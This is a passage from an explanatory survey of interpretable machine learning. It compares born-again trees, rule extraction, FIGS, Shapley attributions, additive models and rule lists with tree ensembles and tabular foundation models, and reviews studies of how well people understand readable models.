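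*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), another complexity study, also warns against drawing immediate practical conclusions from such results, but it maintains that the choice of model matters greatly for explanations at scale. That seems right. A bank that uses a single tree can promise every applicant a minimal reason within a predictable time, but with a large ensemble it would have to test whether it can do so.

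### Born-again trees

The thresholds in a forest cut the space of possible applicants into boxes, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer use this in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) to find the smallest single tree that agrees with a forest on every possible input. Like the optimal-tree solvers in the previous section, their program tries each threshold as a split and solves the two sides separately. A region becomes a leaf if the forest gives the same answer throughout it. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a proposed tree agrees with the forest everywhere.

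Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. For the FICO credit data, the forests had 47 leaves on average and the equivalent trees had as few as 39, which the program found in about a quarter of a second. For a breast cancer data set, the number of leaves rose from 61 in the forests to 890 in the equivalent trees, and the search took 23 minutes. A faster version also produces trees that give the same output as the forest for every input, but they have about 20% more leaves.

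Many of the leaves cover combinations of values that no training record has. When Vidal and colleagues cut the unused branches from their minimum-depth trees, only 16 leaves remained for the credit data and 36 for the breast cancer data. Accuracy on new cases stayed at 69.7% for credit and fell from 95.3% to 94.6% for breast cancer. The pruned tree no longer always agrees with the forest, so someone with an unusual combination of values could receive an explanation of a decision the forest did not make. The bank can avoid this by making its decisions with the pruned tree.

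It is unclear how far this approach extends beyond small forests. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of features, and *PACE* (2026) cautions that an exact single-tree copy may remain very large in practice. The example of the 21 voters shows that some ensembles have no small exact single-tree copy.

An approximate copy can be as small as the user likes, but it may misrepresent the forest. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of replacing a forest with something simpler, using 67 public data sets and 11 simulations. No method was best at everything. In one simulation, the rules that best matched the forest's predictions relied on noticeably different features from those the forest used. Another method, which picks the forest's most typical tree, used features much as the forest did but often predicted differently, and in one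 simulation the typical tree had 671 tests. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, 2026) found that several representative trees generally imitate a forest better than one does, but the reader must then interpret an ensemble again.

### Extracting a short list of rules

Every path in a tree is a rule, such as "if there is a missed payment and the debt ratio is above 0.40, the risk is 60%". *SIRUS* (2019) introduced a method of the same name that predicts yes/no outcomes using the rules that occur most often in a forest. The method first grows a forest whose thresholds can take only a few values, such as the deciles of income, so that different trees can produce exactly the same rule. It then keeps the rules above a chosen frequency and drops those that more frequent rules make redundant. Each remaining rule gives one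 value to people who meet its conditions and another to everyone else, and the model combines these values into a prediction.

This addresses the instability of single trees, because a few new records are unlikely to displace a rule that occurs in a large share of the forest. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS to numerical outcomes and reports that its rule lists are shorter and much more stable than those of other leading rule methods, with comparable accuracy. That comparison does not include full forests. SIRUS also grows its own forest, so its rules describe patterns in the data, not the decisions of a forest the bank already uses. Mairhöfer and colleagues instead trained SIRUS on an existing forest's predictions, which makes its rules a post-hoc explanation of that forest.

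Liu and colleagues instead use optimisation to select a small set of rules from a finished ensemble, choosing those whose weighted sum best fits the known outcomes. The method can also shorten a rule by dropping its last conditions. For the household income survey, ten rules explained 50% of the variation, nearly as much as the full ensemble. In predicting the length of 21,023 intensive care admissions, a single tree explained 21% of the variation, 1,000 boosted trees 32% and ten extracted rules 31%. Across 25 other data sets, reducing the ensemble to ten rules typically lowered the explained variation by about a tenth.

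The ten rules for intensive care fit on a scorecard. For example, having more than 21 different diagnoses adds 1.86 days to the predicted stay. Several rules involve mechanical ventilation together with other conditions, so a doctor has to combine several lines to see how ventilation changes one patient's prediction. Even so, these results suggest that a model a person can check can keep much of an ensemble's advantage over a single tree.

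### Growing a small sum of trees

Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums (FIGS), a method by Tan and colleagues, grows a few small trees together instead of a large ensemble. At each step, it evaluates every possible split in the existing trees and every possible first split of a new tree, then makes the one that most reduces the error left by the sum of all the trees. It stops at a set number of splits. Unlike ordinary boosting, which finishes one tree before starting the next, FIGS can extend an earlier tree.

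Suppose a score rises by one point if condition A holds, and by another if B and C both hold. FIGS can represent this with a one-split tree for A and a two-split tree for B and C. A single tree needs at least five splits, because it must repeat the tests for B and C under both answers to A. When the trees in a sum use separate features, an equivalent single tree generally has at least as many leaves as the product of their leaf counts. For two trees with eight leaves each, that is 64 leaves.

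On a credit data set with 30,000 records and a recidivism data set with 6,172, FIGS used fewer than 15 splits and still beat a random forest of 100 trees. Tan and colleagues also built models to help doctors decide which injured children need further examination. Because these models have to catch nearly all serious injuries, the researchers fixed sensitivity, the share of injured children whom the model flags, and compared specificity, the share of uninjured children whom it correctly clears. For neck injuries at a sensitivity of at least 96%, a single greedy tree had a specificity of 1.5% and FIGS 24.2%. For abdominal injuries at 98% sensitivity, however, the tree cleared 1.4% of uninjured children and FIGS none.

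*FIGS*, an introduction for a wider audience by Singh, Tan and Yu (2022), shows a neck injury model, only as an illustration, with just four splits and an accuracy of about 84%. In the paper's neck injury data, 16.3% of the children were injured, so a model that classified every child as uninjured would also be right about 84% of the time.

FIGS starts to fit chance patterns if it makes too many splits, so Tan and colleagues also averaged 100 FIGS models, each trained on resampled records and random subsets of features. The result was about as accurate as a random forest or XGBoost, but again too large to read. Extracting rules may be the better way to get a small model. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 5 to 30 rules, the rules they extracted consistently explained more of the variation than FIGS did. *RO-FIGS*, a later extension, lets a single split combine several features, which makes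 the trees more expressive but presumably harder to read.

### Dividing the credit among features

Another approach leaves the ensemble as it is and divides its output among the features. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it splits a team's winnings among the players. For a model with n features, let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants generally. The credit for feature i is

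φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S without i. In other words, reveal the applicant's features one at a time, note how much the average output changes when feature i appears, and average this change over all possible orders.

For the three voting trees, let a refusal count as 1 and an approval as 0, and assume that half of all applicants fail each test, independently of the others. The average output is then 0.50. If we learn first that this applicant passes the income test, the chance of refusal falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If we learn it second, the chance falls from 0.75 to 0.50. If we learn it last, the chance stays at 1 because the other two trees have already voted to refuse. Each position is equally likely, so income gets a credit of (−0.25 − 0.25 + 0)/3 = −1/6. The missed payment and the debt ratio get +1/3 each, and years in the job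 gets zero. The credits add up to 1/2, the difference between this refusal and the average output.

The number of sets in the formula grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about a billion for 30 features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gave a fast, exact method for trees, which became known as TreeSHAP. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so a program can handle each tree separately and add up the results. This works for a boosted score or the share of votes, but not for the final yes or no, for which Bassan and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is hard.

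Lundberg and colleagues argue that earlier measures of feature importance were inconsistent because they could lower a feature's score when the model came to rely on it more. They show that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions that avoid this and sum to the model's output.

Critics argue that these credits can mislead people about which features matter to a decision. They call a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason. Income is irrelevant to this refusal, yet it gets −1/6. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can get none. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest credit. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features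 can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no features.

In the loan example, suppose nine in ten applicants fail each test, so that the vote refuses 97.2% of them. For the same applicant, the credits are now +0.056 for the missed payment, +0.056 for the debt ratio and −0.084 for income. Income has the largest credit in magnitude, although no change in income could affect the decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the credits compare this applicant with the average one, and this applicant is unusual in passing the income test. That may interest an analyst who wants to know how the bank's applicants differ, but it is a poor answer for an applicant who can get the loan only by correcting the missed payment or reducing the debts.

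## Additive models and short rules compared with ensembles

Dividing the credit for a decision is much easier if the model is already a sum with one term per feature. A generalized additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted average outcome, which for a yes/no decision is the probability p of "yes". β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a contribution. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where it makes sense to add contributions. For yes/no decisions, that scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale, if every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces additive models to the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani in the 1980s.

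Suppose the bank fits such a model to its past decisions, to predict the log-odds of refusal. The constant is −1.0. For the loan applicant, the missed payment contributes +0.9, the debt ratio of 0.45 contributes +0.7 and the income of 42 thousand contributes −0.2. The curve for years in the job is flat at zero. The total is

−1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.4

and the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. If the bank refuses everyone whose total is above zero, it refuses this applicant.

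These numbers are the whole computation. Everyone with a debt ratio of 0.45 gets +0.7, whatever their income or payment record, so an auditor can see how the model treats debts in general from a single chart of the debt curve. Shapley credits for a boosted ensemble also add up to its score, but two applicants with the same debt ratio can get different credits for it, because the trees test debts together with other features, and the credits don't show how. For the additive model, the Shapley formula just returns 0.9, 0.7, −0.2 and 0, provided that each curve averages zero across applicants.

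The applicant still needs to see the curves as well as the contributions. The +0.9 for one missed payment is measured relative to the average applicant, not to one with a clean record. If the curve gives −0.3 for no missed payments, correcting the record lowers the total by 1.2, to −0.8, and the probability of refusal falls to 31%. Sufficient reasons are easy to check too. A program sets every other feature to the value with the lowest contribution and checks whether the total stays above zero. If the income curve falls to −0.8 for high earners, the missed payment and the debt ratio are not enough to guarantee refusal, since −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.2.

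### How an explainable boosting machine fits its curves

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model whose curves are built from small trees. Training starts with only the model's constant term. The program then grows a shallow tree that may test only the first feature and uses it to correct some of the remaining error. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then returns to the first. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that in ordinary boosting, each tree can split on whichever feature helps most, so a single tree may combine several features.

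After many rounds, each feature has a long series of trees, which the program adds up into one curve. Suppose one tree for the debt ratio gives −0.2 up to 0.40 and +0.3 above it, and another gives −0.1 up to 0.30 and +0.1 above it. Their sum is −0.3 up to 0.30, −0.1 between 0.30 and 0.40, and +0.4 above 0.40. Thousands of trees still add up to one curve, which has more steps and gives exactly the same values as the trees together. The vote of 21 one-question trees in the previous section, which was unwieldy as a single tree, is an additive model with 21 one-step curves.

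Curves for single features can't show that debt ratio matters more at low incomes. To represent this interaction, the model needs pairwise terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as heat maps. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fit the single curves first, then rank all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining error. One of their models uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs among its 46 features.

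Pairwise terms make the curves for single features ambiguous. The program could take 0.2 off the debt curve for high debts and add 0.2 to every high-debt cell of the heat map for debt and income. No prediction would change, but debt would look less important. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes the remedy, called purification, which moves everything that depends on one feature alone back into that feature's curve. The program also shifts each curve so that it averages zero, according to *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies the method to earthquake damage.

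### Features that move together

Correlated features cause a problem that purification does not solve. Suppose everyone in the bank's records who has missed a payment also has high debts, and vice versa. The data then determine only the sum of the two contributions, which is 1.6 for this applicant. A model that assigns the two features 0.9 and 0.7 predicts exactly as well as one that assigns them 1.6 and 0, or 2.0 and −0.4, though a reader of the last model would conclude that high debts help an applicant.

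Training on one feature at a time makes such extreme splits less likely, because neither feature can absorb the whole effect before the model trains on the other. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes this as an effective way to reduce the problem. But the two features then share the effect, so each looks less important than it would alone. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the curves of the features correlated with it. The curves fully describe how the model calculates its predictions, but the bank can't use them to determine what would happen to defaults if borrowers reduced their debts.

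### Rule lists and point scores

A rule list is a tree with a single long branch. The first rule that applies decides the case. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
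4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule, much as the optimal-tree solvers do, and proved it optimal in under a minute. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list has about the same rates of true and false positives and negatives as COMPAS, which uses a much longer survey. This suggests that the additional survey entries contribute little, though it does not establish that either method is accurate enough for bail decisions. The list also allows a 19-year-old man with no record to see exactly why it counts against him.

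A point score is an additive model with whole-number contributions. Rudin gives a five-item example that predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for having two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Someone aged 22 with two prior arrests, neither for violating a local ordinance, has two points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. One point corresponds to 50% and zero to 26.9%, so each point adds 1 to the log-odds.

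RiskSLIM, the program that produced this score, searches for whole-number weights directly because rounding the weights of a logistic regression tends to give inaccurate scores. People have made point scores by hand since at least 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can be unfair, but people can see what makes it unfair.

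### The pneumonia model

A much-cited case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one data set, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

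Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital used the rule to send asthmatics home, they would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

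The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by retraining without that feature. They chose logistic regression anyway, because nobody could tell what other such patterns the networks contained. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the fault. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so rating asthmatics as low-risk made a model's predictions more accurate.

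Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the asthma pattern. This seems likely, since the networks were more accurate than the rules, but the team did not observe it directly. An analyst today could change the asthma entry in a patient's record and see how a network's output changes, and with 46 features it is feasible to repeat this for each one. The analyst would still have to suspect a problem before looking, and effects that depend on several features at once would be harder to find.

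Two decades later, the team trained an additive model with pairwise terms on 9,847 patients from the study and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again as one of the model's 56 terms. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that the network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

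The curves also exposed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve has a strange shape because 91% of patients have a recorded rate of zero and nobody has one between 40 and 120. Apparently the staff entered every normal rate as zero. Risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump may reflect retirement and the second how doctors treat very old patients, though the second could also be an artefact.

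A doctor can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every curve averages zero, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. Retraining without the feature is less safe, because correlated features such as wheezing could take over part of the effect. Redrawing the curve depends on medical judgement, because the data include few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original model is already correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually receive.

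This readability did not reduce accuracy. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosting and 0.846 for a random forest. The original networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. In a second study, which predicted which of about 100,000 hospital patients would return within 30 days, the additive model and boosting both had an AUC of 0.78. The additive model in that study had more than 4,000 terms, so a doctor would look only at the terms that contributed most to a particular patient's prediction.

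### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin wants readable models for high-stakes decisions partly because post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful, and even correct ones may leave out too much. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that matter to a network's output, but doesn't show how the network uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

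Unreadable models are also hard to combine with information from outside the database. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A loan officer using the additive loan model can see that no curve covers guarantors and can adjust the decision for an applicant known to have one.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, since a regulator would not have to prove that an interpretable alternative exists, and it would force companies to try to build one.

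Such rules would achieve little if readable models were usually much worse. Rudin's reason for expecting otherwise concerns the set of all good models for a data set. For a small margin ε, this set is

R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε}

Researchers call the set of models that are about as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set is often large when data are limited. If a bank tests a model on 1,000 loans and its true error rate is 25%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, so it is hard to rank models that are one point apart. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably contains a model that a simpler one can approximate well, which would put the simpler model in the set too. The evidence is indirect. Very different methods, such as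 random forests and neural networks, often perform about equally well on the same data.

By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely to exist in many cases, but it isn't guaranteed, since a large set of accurate models might contain only complicated ones. The argument should work best when outcomes are noisy. Whether a borrower defaults depends on many things missing from the records, such as a later illness, so many models predict it about equally well from the available data. By contrast, the sound a wing makes in a wind tunnel depends closely on a few measured quantities, and a model that misses how they combine will be less accurate.

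A large Rashomon set also means that equally good models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons. Rudin considers this an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but acknowledges that other researchers disagree. One risk is that a bank could choose whichever model makes its decisions look most respectable, so an auditor should ask what the alternatives were.

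### Objections and replies

Companies may have little reason to develop models that anyone can copy. It would be hard to sell a list of three rules. Rudin treats this as the main obstacle and thinks only policy can overcome it, such as paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

Some defenders of secret models argue that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who raise their credit score also become more creditworthy. But this depends on the features used. Lipton gives the example of borrowers who get larger credit lines, which improves their debt ratio without making them more reliable. Rudin's reply seems to be a good reason to choose better features, but not a defence of the scores banks use now.

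Another proposal is to keep the model secret and tell each applicant what change would have reversed the decision, such as $5,000 less debt. Rudin objects that several changes may work and the bank doesn't know which is easiest for a given applicant. Saving money is easier than finding a better-paid job for some applicants but not for others. An applicant who has the curves can work out the easiest change without telling the bank anything.

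Readable models can also take more work to build. Someone has to define what counts as readable in the field and prepare meaningful features, and the search for the best small model can be slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, finds that methods designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that avoiding a flawed decision about bail or treatment is worth the analyst's extra time.

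Being able to read a model can justify some of that effort. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures under New York's streets from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and then correcting them. In 2018, FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box for credit risk and then explain it. An additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the others.

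### Accuracy on tables

These examples come from an advocate of readable models, and larger comparisons give a more mixed picture. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 that represent real prediction tasks on tables and have between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They rate methods on the Elo scale used in chess, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. A method with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win on ten data sets for every one it loses.

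*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a leaderboard with 99 entries. The last column of the table below shows how much lower the best method's error is than the listed method's, averaged over the data sets. All the methods in the table except Kumo-Tabular average several tuned versions of the model.

| Method | Rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
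| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

The EBM beats the random forest more often than not, and LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets. The margin is usually small. By a rough calculation from the last column, the EBM's errors are about 4% larger than LightGBM's. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than an average of several, has a rating of 1,220.

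The averages don't show how much results differ between data sets, as these figures from Erickson and colleagues do. The first four rows give AUC (higher is better), and the last three give the typical size of the error (lower is better).

| Data set | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
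| Customer churn | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.922 |
| Airline satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Concrete strength | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 |
| Drug activity | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Wing noise | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 |

The EBM's deficit is 0.009 on German credit, less than half the usual variation between test samples, and 0.001 on credit card default. But its error is 45% larger than the best boosted ensemble's for wing noise and 18% larger for diamond prices. These results roughly fit the earlier expectation that a simple model will do well when outcomes are noisy and badly when they depend closely on how several measurements combine. They support Rudin's claim for credit, but not as a general rule about tabular data.

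TabArena's leaderboard has no single trees or rule lists, which generally lose more accuracy. Single trees fell well short of ensembles in the previous section's household income and intensive care examples. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes optimal sparse trees, but the interpretable methods that did best at predicting numbers were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data.

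The biggest change since Rudin's paper is tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. The bank gives such a network its past loans and the new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. These models now lead by a wide margin. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which uses a later leaderboard with 109 entries, the top two are again foundation models, LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular. Foundation models are also harder to trace than an ensemble, because a decision can depend on every past loan in the input as well as on the network's weights.

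The foundation models' lead is smaller in accuracy than the ratings suggest. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical gain over boosted trees at two to four percentage points. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averages 0.854 over 49 classification data sets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. On Erickson and colleagues' credit card data, the best foundation model had an AUC of 0.788 and the EBM 0.784. The gap was wider on wing noise, where a foundation model cut the error to 1.07, just over half the EBM's.

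Foundation models are not always best either. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores of 0.819 for XGBoost and 0.773 for TabPFNv2, an older foundation model, on the hospital data set MIMIC. TabPFNv2 did better on diabetes and heart disease. *OmniTabBench* (2026), which covers 3,030 data sets, finds that no family of models is best on all of them.

Sometimes the choice of model matters less than the choice of features. Target leakage occurs when a feature, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis, reveals the answer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of an EBM with nine other classifiers, including boosted trees and two foundation models. A readable model makes leakage easier to spot, because a leaking feature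 is likely to have a suspiciously steep curve.

A bank with data like these would lose very little accuracy by using an additive model, which would help it explain rejections to applicants. The readable model is substantially worse at predicting wing noise, and an engineer making those predictions has no applicants who need an explanation.

### Why pixels and words are different

Additive models need features that are meaningful alone or in pairs, such as income. The brightness of one pixel isn't meaningful in this way, because moving the camera slightly puts the same bird on different pixels and changes nearly every number. Recognising the bird depends on the arrangement of thousands of pixels, which pairwise terms can't capture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels also has 150,528 numbers and more than 11 billion pairs, which is too many to read. Rudin accepts that using only a few pixels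 makes no sense as a form of interpretability, and that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and sound than for tables.

A word means more on its own than a pixel does, but its contribution depends on the words around it. "Good" should raise the score of a film review, except after "not" or in "good actors wasted on a bad script". Gao and colleagues note that additive models were too limited for complex language tasks. Neural additive models replace each curve with a small network, which allows more flexible curves but still adds up the contributions of separate words.

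For images, Rudin suggests letting a network find the features while keeping the last step readable. During training, a prototype network picks out parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new image, it compares parts of the image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. Later designs for language models similarly add up the contributions of named concepts. The final sum is as easy to check as the loan applicant's score, but the network that computes how closely one bird's throat resembles another's is still unreadable.

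## How large a model a person can follow

Every part of a model can make sense on its own while the whole is too long to read. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, trained a model that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 features, each raised to a fitted power:

score = 5.91 × (interest received)^1.19 × (last payment)^−0.85 × (time since last payment)^0.86 × …

A larger value raises the risk if its power is positive and lowers it if the power is negative. The whole formula is visible, but few applicants or regulators would want to read 42 such factors.

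The researchers then looked for parts they could remove. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term, β log x, for each feature, where β is the power. Dropping some features changes the logarithm of the score by at most

L × Σ |β|

where the sum runs over the dropped features and L is the largest absolute value that log x can take. It therefore makes sense to drop the smallest powers first. If every feature lies between 0.1 and 1 after scaling, L is 2.3, and dropping a feature with a power of 0.05 changes the score by a factor of at most 1.12.

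On four financial data sets, this pruning barely reduced predictive performance. The researchers also replaced the remaining powers with their signs. For the loan data, that gives a rule based on seven features that predicts default when, among other conditions, the interest received and the time since the last payment are high and the last payment is low. Such a rule can predict defaults well and still rank borrowers differently from the original formula, so a lender that publishes the short rule should also use it to make decisions. Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simpler versions easier to read. That was only their opinion, but other studies have tested what people can do with a readable model.

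### Using a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, some participants saw a model with two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the rest saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

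For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, since participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

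The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate was far too high because it adds the full $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with lower prices.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that guessing the model's prediction just beforehand pulled people's own estimates towards it. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights made essentially no difference to how well they corrected the model, but it still made participants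 who saw no message worse at it.

In the first two experiments, people who used the eight-feature model with visible weights were worst at guessing its predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the least accurate price estimates. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, but it appeared in both experiments. Eight weights are few compared with the 56 terms of the pneumonia model in the previous section. But the participants were laypeople with a few minutes' practice, and a doctor who uses the same model every day might do better.

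The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment by noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the model's predicted price. So readability helped people looking for faults in the model, but not people working on a case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

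### Length, depth and memory

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured what makes rules slow to use. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analyzed results from 367, excluding the rest mainly for failing the practice questions. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer.

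| Change | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.0–1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6–2.4 s |
| One more concept | about 6 s |
| Asking whether a changed input alters the answer, instead of asking for a prediction | 14–21 s |

The effects of lines and terms were statistically significant in only one of the two subjects (food and medicine). The last row comes from the experiments on length. Longer rules had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. However, participants answered questions about changed inputs less accurately as well as more slowly.

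A concept here is a combination of conditions that appears in several rules. In the loan example, "overstretched" could stand for a debt ratio above 0.40 and an income below 50 thousand. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule spelled out the combination than when it used a name defined at the top. Defining new terms makes rules shorter but gives the reader something to look up. A name that the reader already knows might not slow them down in this way.

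A model's format also affects how well people can follow it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared three formats with business students who had used none of them before. The students did best with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions so that exactly one entry applies to each case.

How hard a tree is to follow depends on how much of it a question involves. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues gave 69 students and specialists questions about trees that classify animals and have 3 to 11 leaves. Respondents were right 97.6% of the time when they classified an animal, which requires following only a single path. They were right 87.7% of the time when asked which features would need to change for the animal to land in a different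 class. When they had to look through the whole tree to find an unusual property within a class, such as being a flightless bird, they were right only 72.8% of the time, with 89% for data-mining experts and 64% for students. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the amount of tree people had to read may not explain the whole gap.

People slowed down more consistently when a question required a deeper leaf than when the tree had more leaves. But when respondents rated whole trees, their ratings correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97 across 11 trees) than with depth (0.57).

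A recent experiment comes close to Barnett's blank-paper test, in which someone runs a model from memory. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, showed 340 people a small decision tree, a linear model with three or six weights, or a mixture of the two. The trees were two or three levels deep, so none had more than eight leaves. Each explanation approximated a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms, and agreed with the network on 90% of cases. Participants predicted the network's answer, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory.

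People who had studied the tree were right about 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines with the tree in view, and 63.9% of each from memory. Guessing would give 50%. People who had studied weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, but even with the weights in view they were right about only 65.6% of mushrooms. Another 300 people did not take part because they had failed a comprehension check, so the general public would probably do worse.

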